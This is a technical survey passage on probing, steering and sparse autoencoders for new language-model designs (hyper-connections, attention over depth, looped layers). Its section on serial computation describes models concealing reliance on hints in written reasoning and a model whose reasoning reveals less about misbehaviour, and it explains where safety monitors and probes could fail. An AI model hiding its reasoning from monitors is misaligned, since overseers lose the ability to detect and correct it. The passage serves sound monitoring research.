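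Superposition causes interference between features. Suppose 100 features are present with strength 1, and a probe looks along the direction of a feature that is absent. Each of the 100 adds or subtracts about 0.016 from the probe's score. Random contributions grow with the square root of their number, so the score is typically off by $10 \times 0.016 = 0.16$. A feature that is present scores about 1, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies almost every feature correctly. But out of a million features, about 700 absent ones will still score above 0.5. With 1,000 features present at once, the typical error is 0.49 and the scores are of little use. Superposition therefore works only if each text involves a small share of all features, and even then an unrelated combination of features can set off a monitoring probe.

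Garg and colleagues compared how many dimensions linear probes and nonlinear methods need to recover features. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$. For linear probes, a number proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and no arrangement of directions can do much better. If ten times as many features are present at once, a nonlinear method needs roughly ten times as many dimensions, while linear probes need close to a hundred times as many. A model could therefore store features as directions and still have too many of them for linear probes to read accurately.

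Nobody has shown that large language models use superposition. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues note that this can happen even when there are no more features than neurons. They also think that ordinary architectures permit superposition but neural networks don't require it. Developers could limit it by training models in which only a few weights or neurons can take part in each computation.

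### Why features might be linear

In 2013, before the transformer existed, Mikolov and colleagues found linear structure in the word vectors of recurrent language models, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Word vectors from GloVe, a 2014 method, solved 75% of one set of such analogies but fewer than 30% of a larger and more varied set. Still, because linear structure also appears in these older models, an explanation of it that relies only on the parts of a transformer cannot be complete.

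One explanation is that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so a direction written by an early layer remains available to later ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argued in 2022 that linear features are also easy for the next layer to use, because a neuron can detect one with a single dot product. This second argument applies to any network that alternates linear maps with nonlinear functions, with or without a residual stream. To test the role of addition, researchers could train two otherwise identical networks on the same text, one whose layers add to the running vector and one whose layers replace it. In designs with several residual streams, covered in the next section, layers still add their outputs, but by a different rule.

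The output layer could also be responsible. Let $h$ be the final vector and $u_y$ the row of the unembedding matrix for word $y$. The softmax then gives

$$\log \frac{p(\text{greet})}{p(\text{greets})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{greet}} - u_{\text{greets}})$$

To make the plural verb more likely relative to the singular one, the model must increase the component of $h$ along one fixed direction. This makes linear structure in the last layer almost unavoidable, but Lee and colleagues point out that it proves nothing about earlier layers. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for properties such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. To test whether probes work because the output layer is linear, researchers could use a model with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding matrix. If probes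 in its middle layers worked as well as before, the linear output layer would not be the reason.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look to the task of predicting text. Consider contexts that leave a person's gender open. Suppose that in every such context, "king" is as likely relative to "queen" as "man" is relative to "woman". By the formula above, each context's final vector $h$ must then satisfy

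$$h \cdot \big[(u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}}) - (u_{\text{man}} - u_{\text{woman}})\big] = 0$$

The two differences are therefore equal in every direction that these contexts use. The argument depends on a softmax and suitable statistics in the text, but not on how the layers compute $h$. Researchers could test it by keeping the network the same and changing the text so that the ratios no longer match.

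Some evidence suggests that training data affect whether a model represents a relation linearly. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B represent the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, the two kinds of relation are distinguished by how often the paired names occur together in the training text. Earlier work had found that models learn both relations well, so a model can know a fact without representing the relation linearly.

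Jiang and colleagues also found linear structure in simulations where the ratios did not match, so they proposed gradient descent as a further cause. They proved that, in a simplified version of the task with fixed context vectors, gradient descent turns all the difference vectors for a concept toward the same direction.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated how this alignment develops during training. Take the vector from singular to plural in formal text and the same vector in casual text, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between them. In a two-layer linear network, $\alpha$ ends at

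$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

Here $\nu_x$ measures how strongly the effect of number in the inputs depends on formality, relative to the effect of number itself, and $\nu_y$ measures the same for the targets. If $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, the two vectors end with a cosine of 0.82. If the effect of number in the targets doesn't depend on formality, the cosine reaches 1 whatever the inputs are.

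The value of $\alpha$ matters to anyone who fits a probe on one kind of text and uses it on another. Suppose singular and plural activations in casual text lie four standard deviations apart. A probe fitted on formal text would misclassify about 2% of casual examples if $\alpha = 1$, but 16% if $\alpha = 0.5$.

Several design changes would test this theory. Greater depth should improve alignment, and the size of the initial weights should affect how high alignment gets during training. Nonlinear functions should weaken alignment. Yang and colleagues found that removing these functions where the probe reads improved both alignment and probes' performance on new kinds of data in Gemma 4 and the image model DINOv3. Changing the optimizer would also test the theory, which assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers use Adam or Muon.

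Today's hybrids and sparse-attention models keep all four ingredients, so they can't be used to determine which explanation is right. Diffusion language models change only the prediction task. All four explanations therefore suggest that linear probes will keep working in the residual streams of these models. We can infer little from any of the explanations about the states inside recurrent layers.

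### Circles, spirals and other exceptions

Some properties need more than one direction. According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees on a unit circle, each following day is another 51.4 degrees around. Saturday is at 257 degrees, and adding two days leads back to Monday. A single direction cannot identify the day. For example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62. Two coordinates are enough, and Yao and colleagues stress that the models use this two-dimensional structure to calculate with days.

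The circle is therefore a counterexample to the claim that each property is stored along a single direction, but a linear probe with two outputs can still read the day. Steering is harder because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no fixed vector moves every day forward by one.

Other researchers found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit additions along spirals, and that Llama 3 70B does the same for the periodic table. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly tracks line position along a twisting curve. Csordás and colleagues found a more radical example in GRUs, simpler relatives of the LSTM. These recurrent networks use concentric layers to represent a token's position, so that position affects the length of a vector rather than its direction. A GRU has no separate residual stream and keeps everything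 in its state. If the recurrent states of hybrids work similarly, probes that succeed in the residual stream could fail on those states.

Most of these exceptions involve ordered or repeating quantities, which naturally form curves, so they may matter less for properties such as harmfulness, which researchers usually treat as present or absent. But Barez and colleagues warn that finding a direction that changes refusal does not show that the direction captures everything the model represents about refusal.

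### Whether different models arrive at the same geometry

If linear structure comes from the data and the task, separately trained models should end up with similar representations. Huh and colleagues went further in their 2024 Platonic representation hypothesis, predicting that as models improve, their representations converge toward a shared picture of the world, even if one model learns from text and another from images.

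Their main measure compares neighbours. For example, for each of 1,000 captioned photographs, researchers find the ten most similar captions according to a language model and the ten most similar photographs according to an image model, then count the items that appear on both lists. Another common measure, CKA, compares the complete tables of similarities between all items.

How similar two models' representations appear depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues themselves saw only a very weak trend with CKA. Gröger and colleagues later found that wider and deeper models get higher CKA scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. After they corrected for this, only the agreement between close neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues found that even the neighbour measure can depend on how many items researchers compare. Barez and colleagues conclude that the evidence is stronger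 for similar algorithms across models than for similar representations.

A very flexible measure can also show similarity where there is none. With 1,000 texts and activations of 4,096 dimensions, an unconstrained linear map can normally match the activations of any two models exactly. Yao and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters say which differences between models they will ignore.

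Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy connect the two hypotheses in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (May 2026). They propose that different models encode the same attributes for each object. Every model represents an object as a sum of attribute directions, but the directions, their strengths and the errors differ between models. Two objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in any good model, even if the overall geometry differs. This would explain Gröger's result.

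They tested the idea on 24 models of text, images or both. For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary (here 16,384 entries, with 32 to 128 active at a time). The lists of active entries usually agreed better across models than the original activations did, especially between text and image models. Subtracting each model's average activation also improved agreement for every pair. Agreement was higher for common words than for rare ones, as expected if models learn rare words less precisely.

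These results support the proposal but do not rule out others. A sparse autoencoder can only describe activations as sums of directions, so it would miss any other kind of shared structure. Agreement sometimes fell for pairs of models that handle the same kind of data. The largest model had 4 billion parameters. A rival explanation is that models converge on the statistics of which things occur together, though Bangachev and colleagues object that those statistics may differ between training sets and between text and images.

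Experiments that move activations between models provide stronger evidence than similarity scores. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used small transformers that had the same design but were each trained on a single language, with different vocabularies and texts. They used translated sentences to fit a rotation from the English model's activations to the German model's. When they inserted a rotated English activation into the German model as it completed a sentence about a capital city, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. The match between the models' activations therefore does not depend on a shared tokenizer or shared training text.

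In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compared how activations affect output in different models. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to write that word, either immediately or later in the text. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering with the rotated directions was 92% as effective as steering with the best unrestricted linear map. A rotated "elephant minus dog" vector from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, made a vision model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. Rotations also worked between language models and image classifiers trained without text.

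It is surprising that a rotation comes so close, because the training objective does not require it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the softmax gives the same probabilities after any invertible change of coordinates, if the output rows change to match. Two models could therefore make identical predictions with very different angles between their features. Jiang and colleagues offer a possible reason why this does not happen. In their analysis, gradient descent favours solutions where independent concepts are almost at right angles, which would give different models similar angles.

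### What "the same up to a rotation" offers a safety researcher

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so if two models differed by an exact rotation, any relation between directions in one would hold in the other. For example, two properties with well-separated directions in model A would be equally well separated in model B. The same map would also transfer both probes and steering vectors, whereas under a general linear map, researchers would have to transform probes and steering vectors differently.

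Even when a rotation is known to exist, it still has to be found. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that the standard method for finding it needs matched examples and the same number of dimensions in both models. Murphy and Brostow avoid the requirement of equal dimensions by rotating only the part of the space that the two models share. Matched examples are easy to get for language models because both models can be given the same prompts, but the prompts must vary in the property of interest, as Armstrong and colleagues found with refusal.

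A map can also fit well on average and still fail on the one direction that matters. If a safety-relevant direction accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, a map that gets it completely wrong can still fit the other 99.9%. The results on rare words suggest that unusual concepts may match worst, and some safety monitors look for rare events. Alarm thresholds also need checking, because activations in one model can be several times as long as in another. Murphy and Brostow set the steering strength separately for each receiving model.

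The evidence has gaps that matter for current models. Murphy and Brostow tested words rather than safety behaviour, and they used base language models, which lack the post-training that teaches most refusals. All the language models in their experiments and in Zhou's were transformers. Some evidence suggests similar geometry in other designs. A rotation aligned the later layers of convolutional image networks, trained from different starting weights, as accurately as a general linear map did, and Zeng and colleagues used linear maps to swap recurrent layers between two hybrids. But neither result shows that a rotation can carry a safety probe from a transformer to a hybrid. Researchers could test this directly with models like the Qwen Team's matched transformer and hybrid. After giving both the same post-training, they could fit a rotation on varied prompts, use it to transfer a probe for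 harmful requests, and compare that probe with one fitted on the hybrid itself.

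## Several residual streams, attention over depth and looped layers

In an ordinary transformer, "layer 20 of the residual stream" means one vector per token, and later layers can use whatever that vector holds until one of them removes it. Three designs from 2026 change this. DeepSeek-V4 has several residual streams, each layer of Kimi K3 selects among the outputs of earlier layers, and GLM-5.4 runs some of its layers twice.

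*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a layer's input in an ordinary transformer is the sum of the token's embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, each with a weight of one. In DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, which use the first two designs, the input is still a weighted sum of these vectors, but the model computes the weights, which can differ between tokens. Each weight multiplies a whole vector, so it changes the size of an earlier layer's output but not its direction. A probe's direction may therefore remain useful even if its alarm threshold stops working.

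### Hyper-connections

Zhu and colleagues introduced hyper-connections in 2024. A model with this design keeps $n$ residual streams for each token, usually four. They form a matrix $x_l$ with one row per stream, which each attention or feed-forward layer updates:

$$x_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,x_l + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\,F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\,x_l)$$

$H_{\text{pre}}$ is a row of $n$ weights that combines the streams into one vector, the layer's only input. $H_{\text{post}}$ is another row of $n$ weights, which sets how much of the layer's output goes into each stream. $H_{\text{res}}$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that mixes the existing streams. The model computes all three from the token's current streams and some learned constants.

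Suppose a model has two streams, and an attention layer at "car" in "The boys near the car" produces an output whose plural component is 1. If $H_{\text{post}}$ is $(1.5, 0.5)$, the streams then hold 1.5 and 0.5. If the next layer has $H_{\text{pre}} = (0.9, 0.1)$, it receives $0.9 \times 1.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.4$. At the same step, $H_{\text{res}}$ moves part of each stream into the other. If $H_{\text{res}}$ has 0.8 on its diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, the streams end up with 1.3 and 0.7, plus whatever the layer adds.

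The mixing brings most of the benefit. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, found that hyper-connections lowered the training loss by 0.027, of which $H_{\text{res}}$ alone accounted for 0.022. The mixing also makes training unstable, because the signal passes through one mixing matrix after another. If each matrix enlarged the signal by 10%, 84 of them would enlarge it about 3,000 times. The paper reports peak amplification of about that size in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps.

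Their remedy is manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, the version in DeepSeek-V4. It requires $H_{\text{res}}$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to one. Because the rows sum to one, each new stream starts as a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot produce a value larger than the largest already there. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this limit holds over any number of layers. The model approximates such a matrix by making all entries positive and then rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. Even with this approximation, the largest amplification fell from about 3,000 to 1.6. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on MMLU with mHC and 59.0% with an ordinary stream. In DeepSeek's larger training runs, four streams added 6.7% to the training time.

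### Probing and steering with four streams

"Layer 20 of the stream" now refers to four vectors, and a probe on only one of them can give a misleading result. In the example, the first stream's plural score fell from 1.5 to 1.3 although the model had lost nothing. The constraint would also allow a complete swap of the two streams, which would have lowered the score to 0.5.

One replacement is the average of the streams. Because each column of $H_{\text{res}}$ sums to one, mixing leaves the average unchanged (here at 1.0), and only a layer's output can change it. The average therefore behaves like an ordinary residual stream whose layers write with varying strength. But it misses anything the model stores as a difference between streams. If one stream holds $+1$ and the other $-1$, the average is zero, but a layer with read weights of 0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.8.

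Another option is to probe $H_{\text{pre}}\,x_l$. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this vector is the layer's only input, so a probe on it reads what the layer can use. It may miss information that only later layers use. A probe on all four streams together would avoid both problems, but it has four times as many weights to fit.

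The natural way to steer is to add the same vector to every stream. The rows of $H_{\text{res}}$ sum to one, so the mixing leaves this addition unchanged, as in an ordinary residual stream. Adding the vector to only one of four streams shifts the average by a quarter as much, and the effect on the next layer depends on how strongly that layer reads that stream.

### Whether similar streams do the same work

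In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested what the streams contribute. They trained and released a 781-million-parameter language model that uses mHC with four streams. At each layer, they set two streams to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal. They then restored one of the two and calculated how much of the change this reversed. They kept the mixing matrices at their normal values throughout. The table gives averages over all layers.

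| Streams set to zero | Recovery after restoring the first | Recovery after restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Streams 0 and 2 had similar activations, and restoring either one largely made up for the loss of both. Streams 1 and 3 were also fairly similar by CKA, the measure from the previous section, but restoring stream 3 reversed almost 16 percentage points more of the change than restoring stream 1. Similar streams may therefore not be interchangeable. A probe might read a property equally well from streams 1 and 3, even if intervening on stream 1 had much less effect than intervening on stream 3.

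Restoring any single stream reversed more than half of the change, so the streams hold much of the same information. As in Jiang's deletion experiments, a direction deleted in one place may survive elsewhere, in this case in the other three streams.

These results come from one small model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 2,000 times as many parameters. The small model recalled so few facts that only 65 of 21,919 prompts passed a check for a standard test of factual recall. Peng and colleagues measured general text prediction, so their percentages may not apply to a specific behaviour such as refusal.

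How much the streams differ also depends on training. Agarwal and colleagues added mHC to ModernBERT, an existing encoder model, and fine-tuned it for two kinds of document search. The streams stayed very similar throughout the network when both tasks used all of them, but when each task had its own streams, the two sets grew apart in the last layers. The converted model starts with every stream equal to the original model's activation, so a probe fitted on the original would at first work on any stream. Nobody seems to have tracked how such a probe's accuracy changes during fine-tuning.

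More streams may bring more duplication. *xHC* (2026) notes that a layer produces only one output vector, which it adds to every stream in different amounts. Going from 4 to 16 streams with mHC lowered the loss by only 0.006 and required 32% more training compute. The paper's own design has 16 streams, but each layer updates only four, most of them chosen separately for each token. Every layer still reads all 16, so a probe on the layer's input would work as before. However, a probe on one stream might read a value that many layers had not updated.

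### Attention over depth

Attention residuals, the design in Kimi K3, keep the layers' outputs separate instead of adding them into a running total. Let $v_0$ be the token's embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, the input to layer $l$ is

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(w_l \cdot \text{norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1} \exp\big(w_l \cdot \text{norm}(v_j)\big)}$$

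This is softmax attention over the earlier layers at one token rather than over earlier tokens. Each layer $l$ has its own learned query $w_l$, which is the same for every token. The attention weights still vary between tokens because the layer outputs $v_i$ differ.

Compared with an ordinary transformer, this design changes what a layer computes only when the layer weights its sources unequally. If the weights were equal, $h_l$ would be the ordinary residual stream divided by the number of sources, and normalization would remove that difference in size.

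Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so Kimi K3 uses a block version of attention over depth. According to Raschka, it divides its 93 layers into eight groups. The outputs within a group add up as usual, and each layer attends to the embedding, the totals of the finished groups and the running total of its own group.

In this design, no single vector passes from layer 20 to layer 21. Suppose the second group's total has a plural component of 2. A later layer that gives this total a weight of 0.4 receives a plural component of 0.8, and the next layer, which gives it a weight of 0.05, receives 0.1. A probe on the layers' inputs would show the plural signal almost disappearing between these two layers, even though the stored total has not changed.

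The probe can read the stored totals instead, which do not change once a group is finished. A researcher can also add the embedding and all the totals up to layer 20 with equal weights. That sum corresponds to the old residual stream, though the model never learned to use it in this form. A probe on $h_{20}$, by contrast, tests what layer 20 received.

This architecture affects steering more than probing. In an ordinary transformer, a vector added to the stream at layer 20 also reaches every later layer. In this architecture, a vector added to $h_{20}$ directly reaches only layer 20, and it affects later layers only through layer 20's output. To get a lasting effect, the researcher has to add the vector to a stored total. But the model also computes the attention weights from these totals, so the added vector can change how strongly later layers read the total. Doubling the steering strength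 may then have much more or much less than twice the effect.

Ablation carries over more easily, because if a researcher deletes a direction from the embedding and from every layer's output, no weighted sum of those vectors can contain it.

Both designs seem to improve on the ordinary stream, so developers have a reason to keep them. Qin and colleagues estimate that an ordinary transformer needs 1.30 times as much training compute to match a model with mHC and 1.35 times as much to match one with attention residuals. The figure rises to 1.58 for their own extension, which gives each layer several sets of attention weights over depth and combines each stored output with those of up to 11 preceding tokens. A layer at "car" can therefore read information from "boys" directly. The paper also describes a related design, Gated Residual, which scales each coordinate separately when a layer reads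 the streams. This scaling can change a feature's direction as well as its strength, so a probe fitted on the streams might fail on the layer's input.

### Layers that run more than once

A looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers several times with the same weights. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, as Maier (2026) notes in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*. If $L_{\text{fixed}}$ layers run once and $L_{\text{loop}}$ layers run $T$ times, the token passes through

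$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T\,L_{\text{loop}}$$

layers in total. GLM-5.4 has 78 layers and runs layers 27 to 54 twice, which gives $50 + 2 \times 28 = 106$. Z.ai says that this makes the model comparable to others with three or four times as many parameters, but Maier points out that it published no benchmark scores for the model.

A layer number alone no longer identifies an activation. Layer 20 of GLM-5.4 lies before the loop and runs once. In the 4-billion-parameter looped model that NVIDIA released in October, layer 20 lies inside the loop and runs twice, as the 20th and 40th steps of the computation. A probe there needs a pass number as well as a layer number. A probe fitted on one pass may work on the other, because both passes use the same weights and so read the same directions, but the activations may be distributed differently.

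Existing software can go wrong on looped layers without an error message. Code that records a layer's activation each time the layer runs may overwrite the activation from the first pass with the one from the second. Code that adds a steering vector at that layer will add it twice. Setting the layer's weights to zero removes both passes, so a researcher testing only one has to change that pass's activations instead.

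How much an intervention in one pass affects later passes depends on the design. In GLM-5.4, each pass has a separate gate that controls how much of a layer's update enters the residual stream. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines, runs its middle 12 layers three times. Every pass starts from the output of the first six layers and receives only a gated message from the previous pass. A vector added during the first pass may therefore hardly reach the third, but adding it to the output of the first six layers would affect all three passes.

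Outsiders cannot yet try any of this on GLM-5.4 because Z.ai has not released the weights. It says it plans to do so after "completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). The NVIDIA model and Inkling 2 Mini are already available under open licences.

### Serial computation and written reasoning

Looping also affects a safety method that doesn't look inside the model. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. One argument for relying on this monitoring is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to write something down, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*.

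The limit is on serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a text lists who reports to whom in a company, and the model has to follow the chain upward from Maria Rossi. If each lookup takes ten layers, a model with 78 layers can do seven in a row before it must produce a token. A longer prompt does not help, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. But if the model writes down the name it has reached, that name becomes input to the first layer, and the model can do another seven lookups. To follow a chain of 30 lookups, the model therefore has to write some intermediate results in the text.

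With 106 layer steps, the same model could do ten lookups per token. The argument still holds for 30 lookups, but it no longer covers chains of eight to ten. Distinct layers would raise the limit just as much, and Kimi K3 already has 93. But looping lets developers add serial steps without adding parameters, so the limit could rise quickly if they chose to run more passes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warned that the usefulness of written reasoning may depend on how developers currently train their models.

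Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of looping in two small Ouro models, which can run with different numbers of passes. They put a hint in each question and checked whether the written reasoning revealed that the model had relied on it. When prompts pressed the models to conceal that reliance, running eight passes instead of the usual four made the reasoning less revealing on three of eight tasks, with no consistent decline on the other five. Neither accuracy nor the length of the reasoning explained the drop.

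Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model with six models without loops and found no sign that it was harder to monitor. This is weaker evidence than the Ouro experiment because the models differed in training data and ability as well as architecture. The Ouro experiment changes only the number of passes, but its larger model has just 2.6 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post in which Kuhn and others report that monitoring was less robust for models with recurrent depth in one setting.

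Reasoning can also disappear from the text for reasons other than looping. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, studied how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains, since both abilities could make monitoring harder. Models reasoned better without writing when pretraining had made them better at predicting text, and some architecture changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

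In the example, better pretraining might let the model do a lookup in five layers instead of ten. An ordinary 78-layer model could then do 15 lookups per token, more than the looped model can do at ten layers per lookup. If pretraining does have this effect, the argument would not hold for long even if developers avoided loops.

The two causes are hard to separate for GPT-6 Astra, the case that has drawn the most attention. Its system card, quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Press reports and outside researchers have suggested that Astra has a looped architecture, but it is also more capable than its predecessors, and OpenAI's findings suggest that greater capability could explain at least part of the change.

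OpenAI says a monitor could also examine actions and activations. In a looped model, an activation monitor would have to cover the passes as well as the layers, because an intermediate result, such as the name of Maria's manager, might be readable after the first pass and gone after the second.

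## Feature dictionaries from sparse autoencoders

To fit a probe, a researcher has to know which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without labeled examples. Researchers then work out what each direction represents from the texts that activate it, which can reveal properties that nobody thought to test for. But a direction they interpret as "deception" in one dictionary may be missing from another.

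### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, the sparse code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $D$ is a direction of length one, which researchers call a feature, and the matching number in $z$ sets how much of it goes into the sum. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has coordinates, to allow for superposition. Training minimizes

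$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most entries of the code to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$, where the first coordinate stands for plural and the second for formality. The dictionary has three features: "plural" $(1, 0)$, "formal" $(0, 1)$ and "formal plural" $(0.6, 0.8)$. The table compares four possible codes with $\lambda = 0.1$.

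| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 | 1.2 | 26.2 |

The second and third codes both reproduce the activation exactly, but the third is sparser because it uses one feature instead of two. The last row shows the code an encoder would produce if it only took the dot product of the activation with each feature. This code counts everything twice.

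The best code is $(0, 0, 4.95)$, because the penalty favors numbers that are slightly too small. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest numbers in the code and set the rest to zero.

### A new random seed

The smallest possible change is to retrain the autoencoder from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this while keeping the model, data and data order the same. They paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other, and counted a pair as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder vectors. By that standard, two dictionaries for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

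At least one of the unshared features was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active, but the closest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated. Even among nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

How often features recur depends on the kind of autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured this for GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 dictionaries in their main experiment. The table shows some of their results. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

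| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features that nearly always recur | Features that almost never recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The dictionaries with the most repeatable features therefore reconstruct activations less accurately. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found the same effect of $k$ in Pythia 70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features recurred in all three of their dictionaries, compared with only 3% when 256 were active.

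Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the features that recur across runs damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features more often responded to surface patterns, such as fragments of words. As a group, however, they covered nearly the same subspace in every run. Any two perpendicular directions in a plane describe it equally well, so each run can produce a different pair without losing information. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%.

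A laboratory may not need many runs to predict which features will recur. Lim and colleagues predicted recurrence from six statistics of a single dictionary, scoring 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours recurred more often, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that independent training runs should yield approximately the same dictionary, and calls this a "bare minimum" for uses such as oversight.

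### A larger dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others increased it because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had.

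Larger dictionaries also merge features, as the worked example did with "formal plural". A small dictionary might describe a blue square with "blue" and "square", while a larger one can use a single "blue square" feature, which makes the code sparser. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and it split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

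A narrow feature can also take over some of the cases that a broad one would otherwise cover. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which does not activate on "short" because that word has its own feature. A "deception" feature could likewise miss lies about test results if the dictionary had a separate feature for those.

### Fine-tuning, tested on diffusion models

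Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so a dictionary trained before fine-tuning has a good chance of still fitting afterwards. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. They trained one set of dictionaries on the base model and another on its instruction-tuned version, then replaced the tuned model's activations with reconstructions from each. In five of the six layers they tested, from layer 1 to layer 23, the two sets affected the model's predictions almost equally. In layer 27, the deepest, the base model's dictionary worsened predictions much more than the tuned model's dictionary did when the tuned model was answering instructions.

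This test measures whether the dictionary still reconstructs activations well, so a feature could pass it even if its meaning had shifted. The result for layer 27 is a particular concern for safety features because models learn much of their refusal behaviour in post-training.

The study also shows that sparse autoencoders work on diffusion language models. The researchers trained separate dictionaries on masked and unmasked positions, and both produced features that another language model could describe. In early layers, replacing Dream's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions sometimes improved its predictions, which rarely happens in ordinary models.

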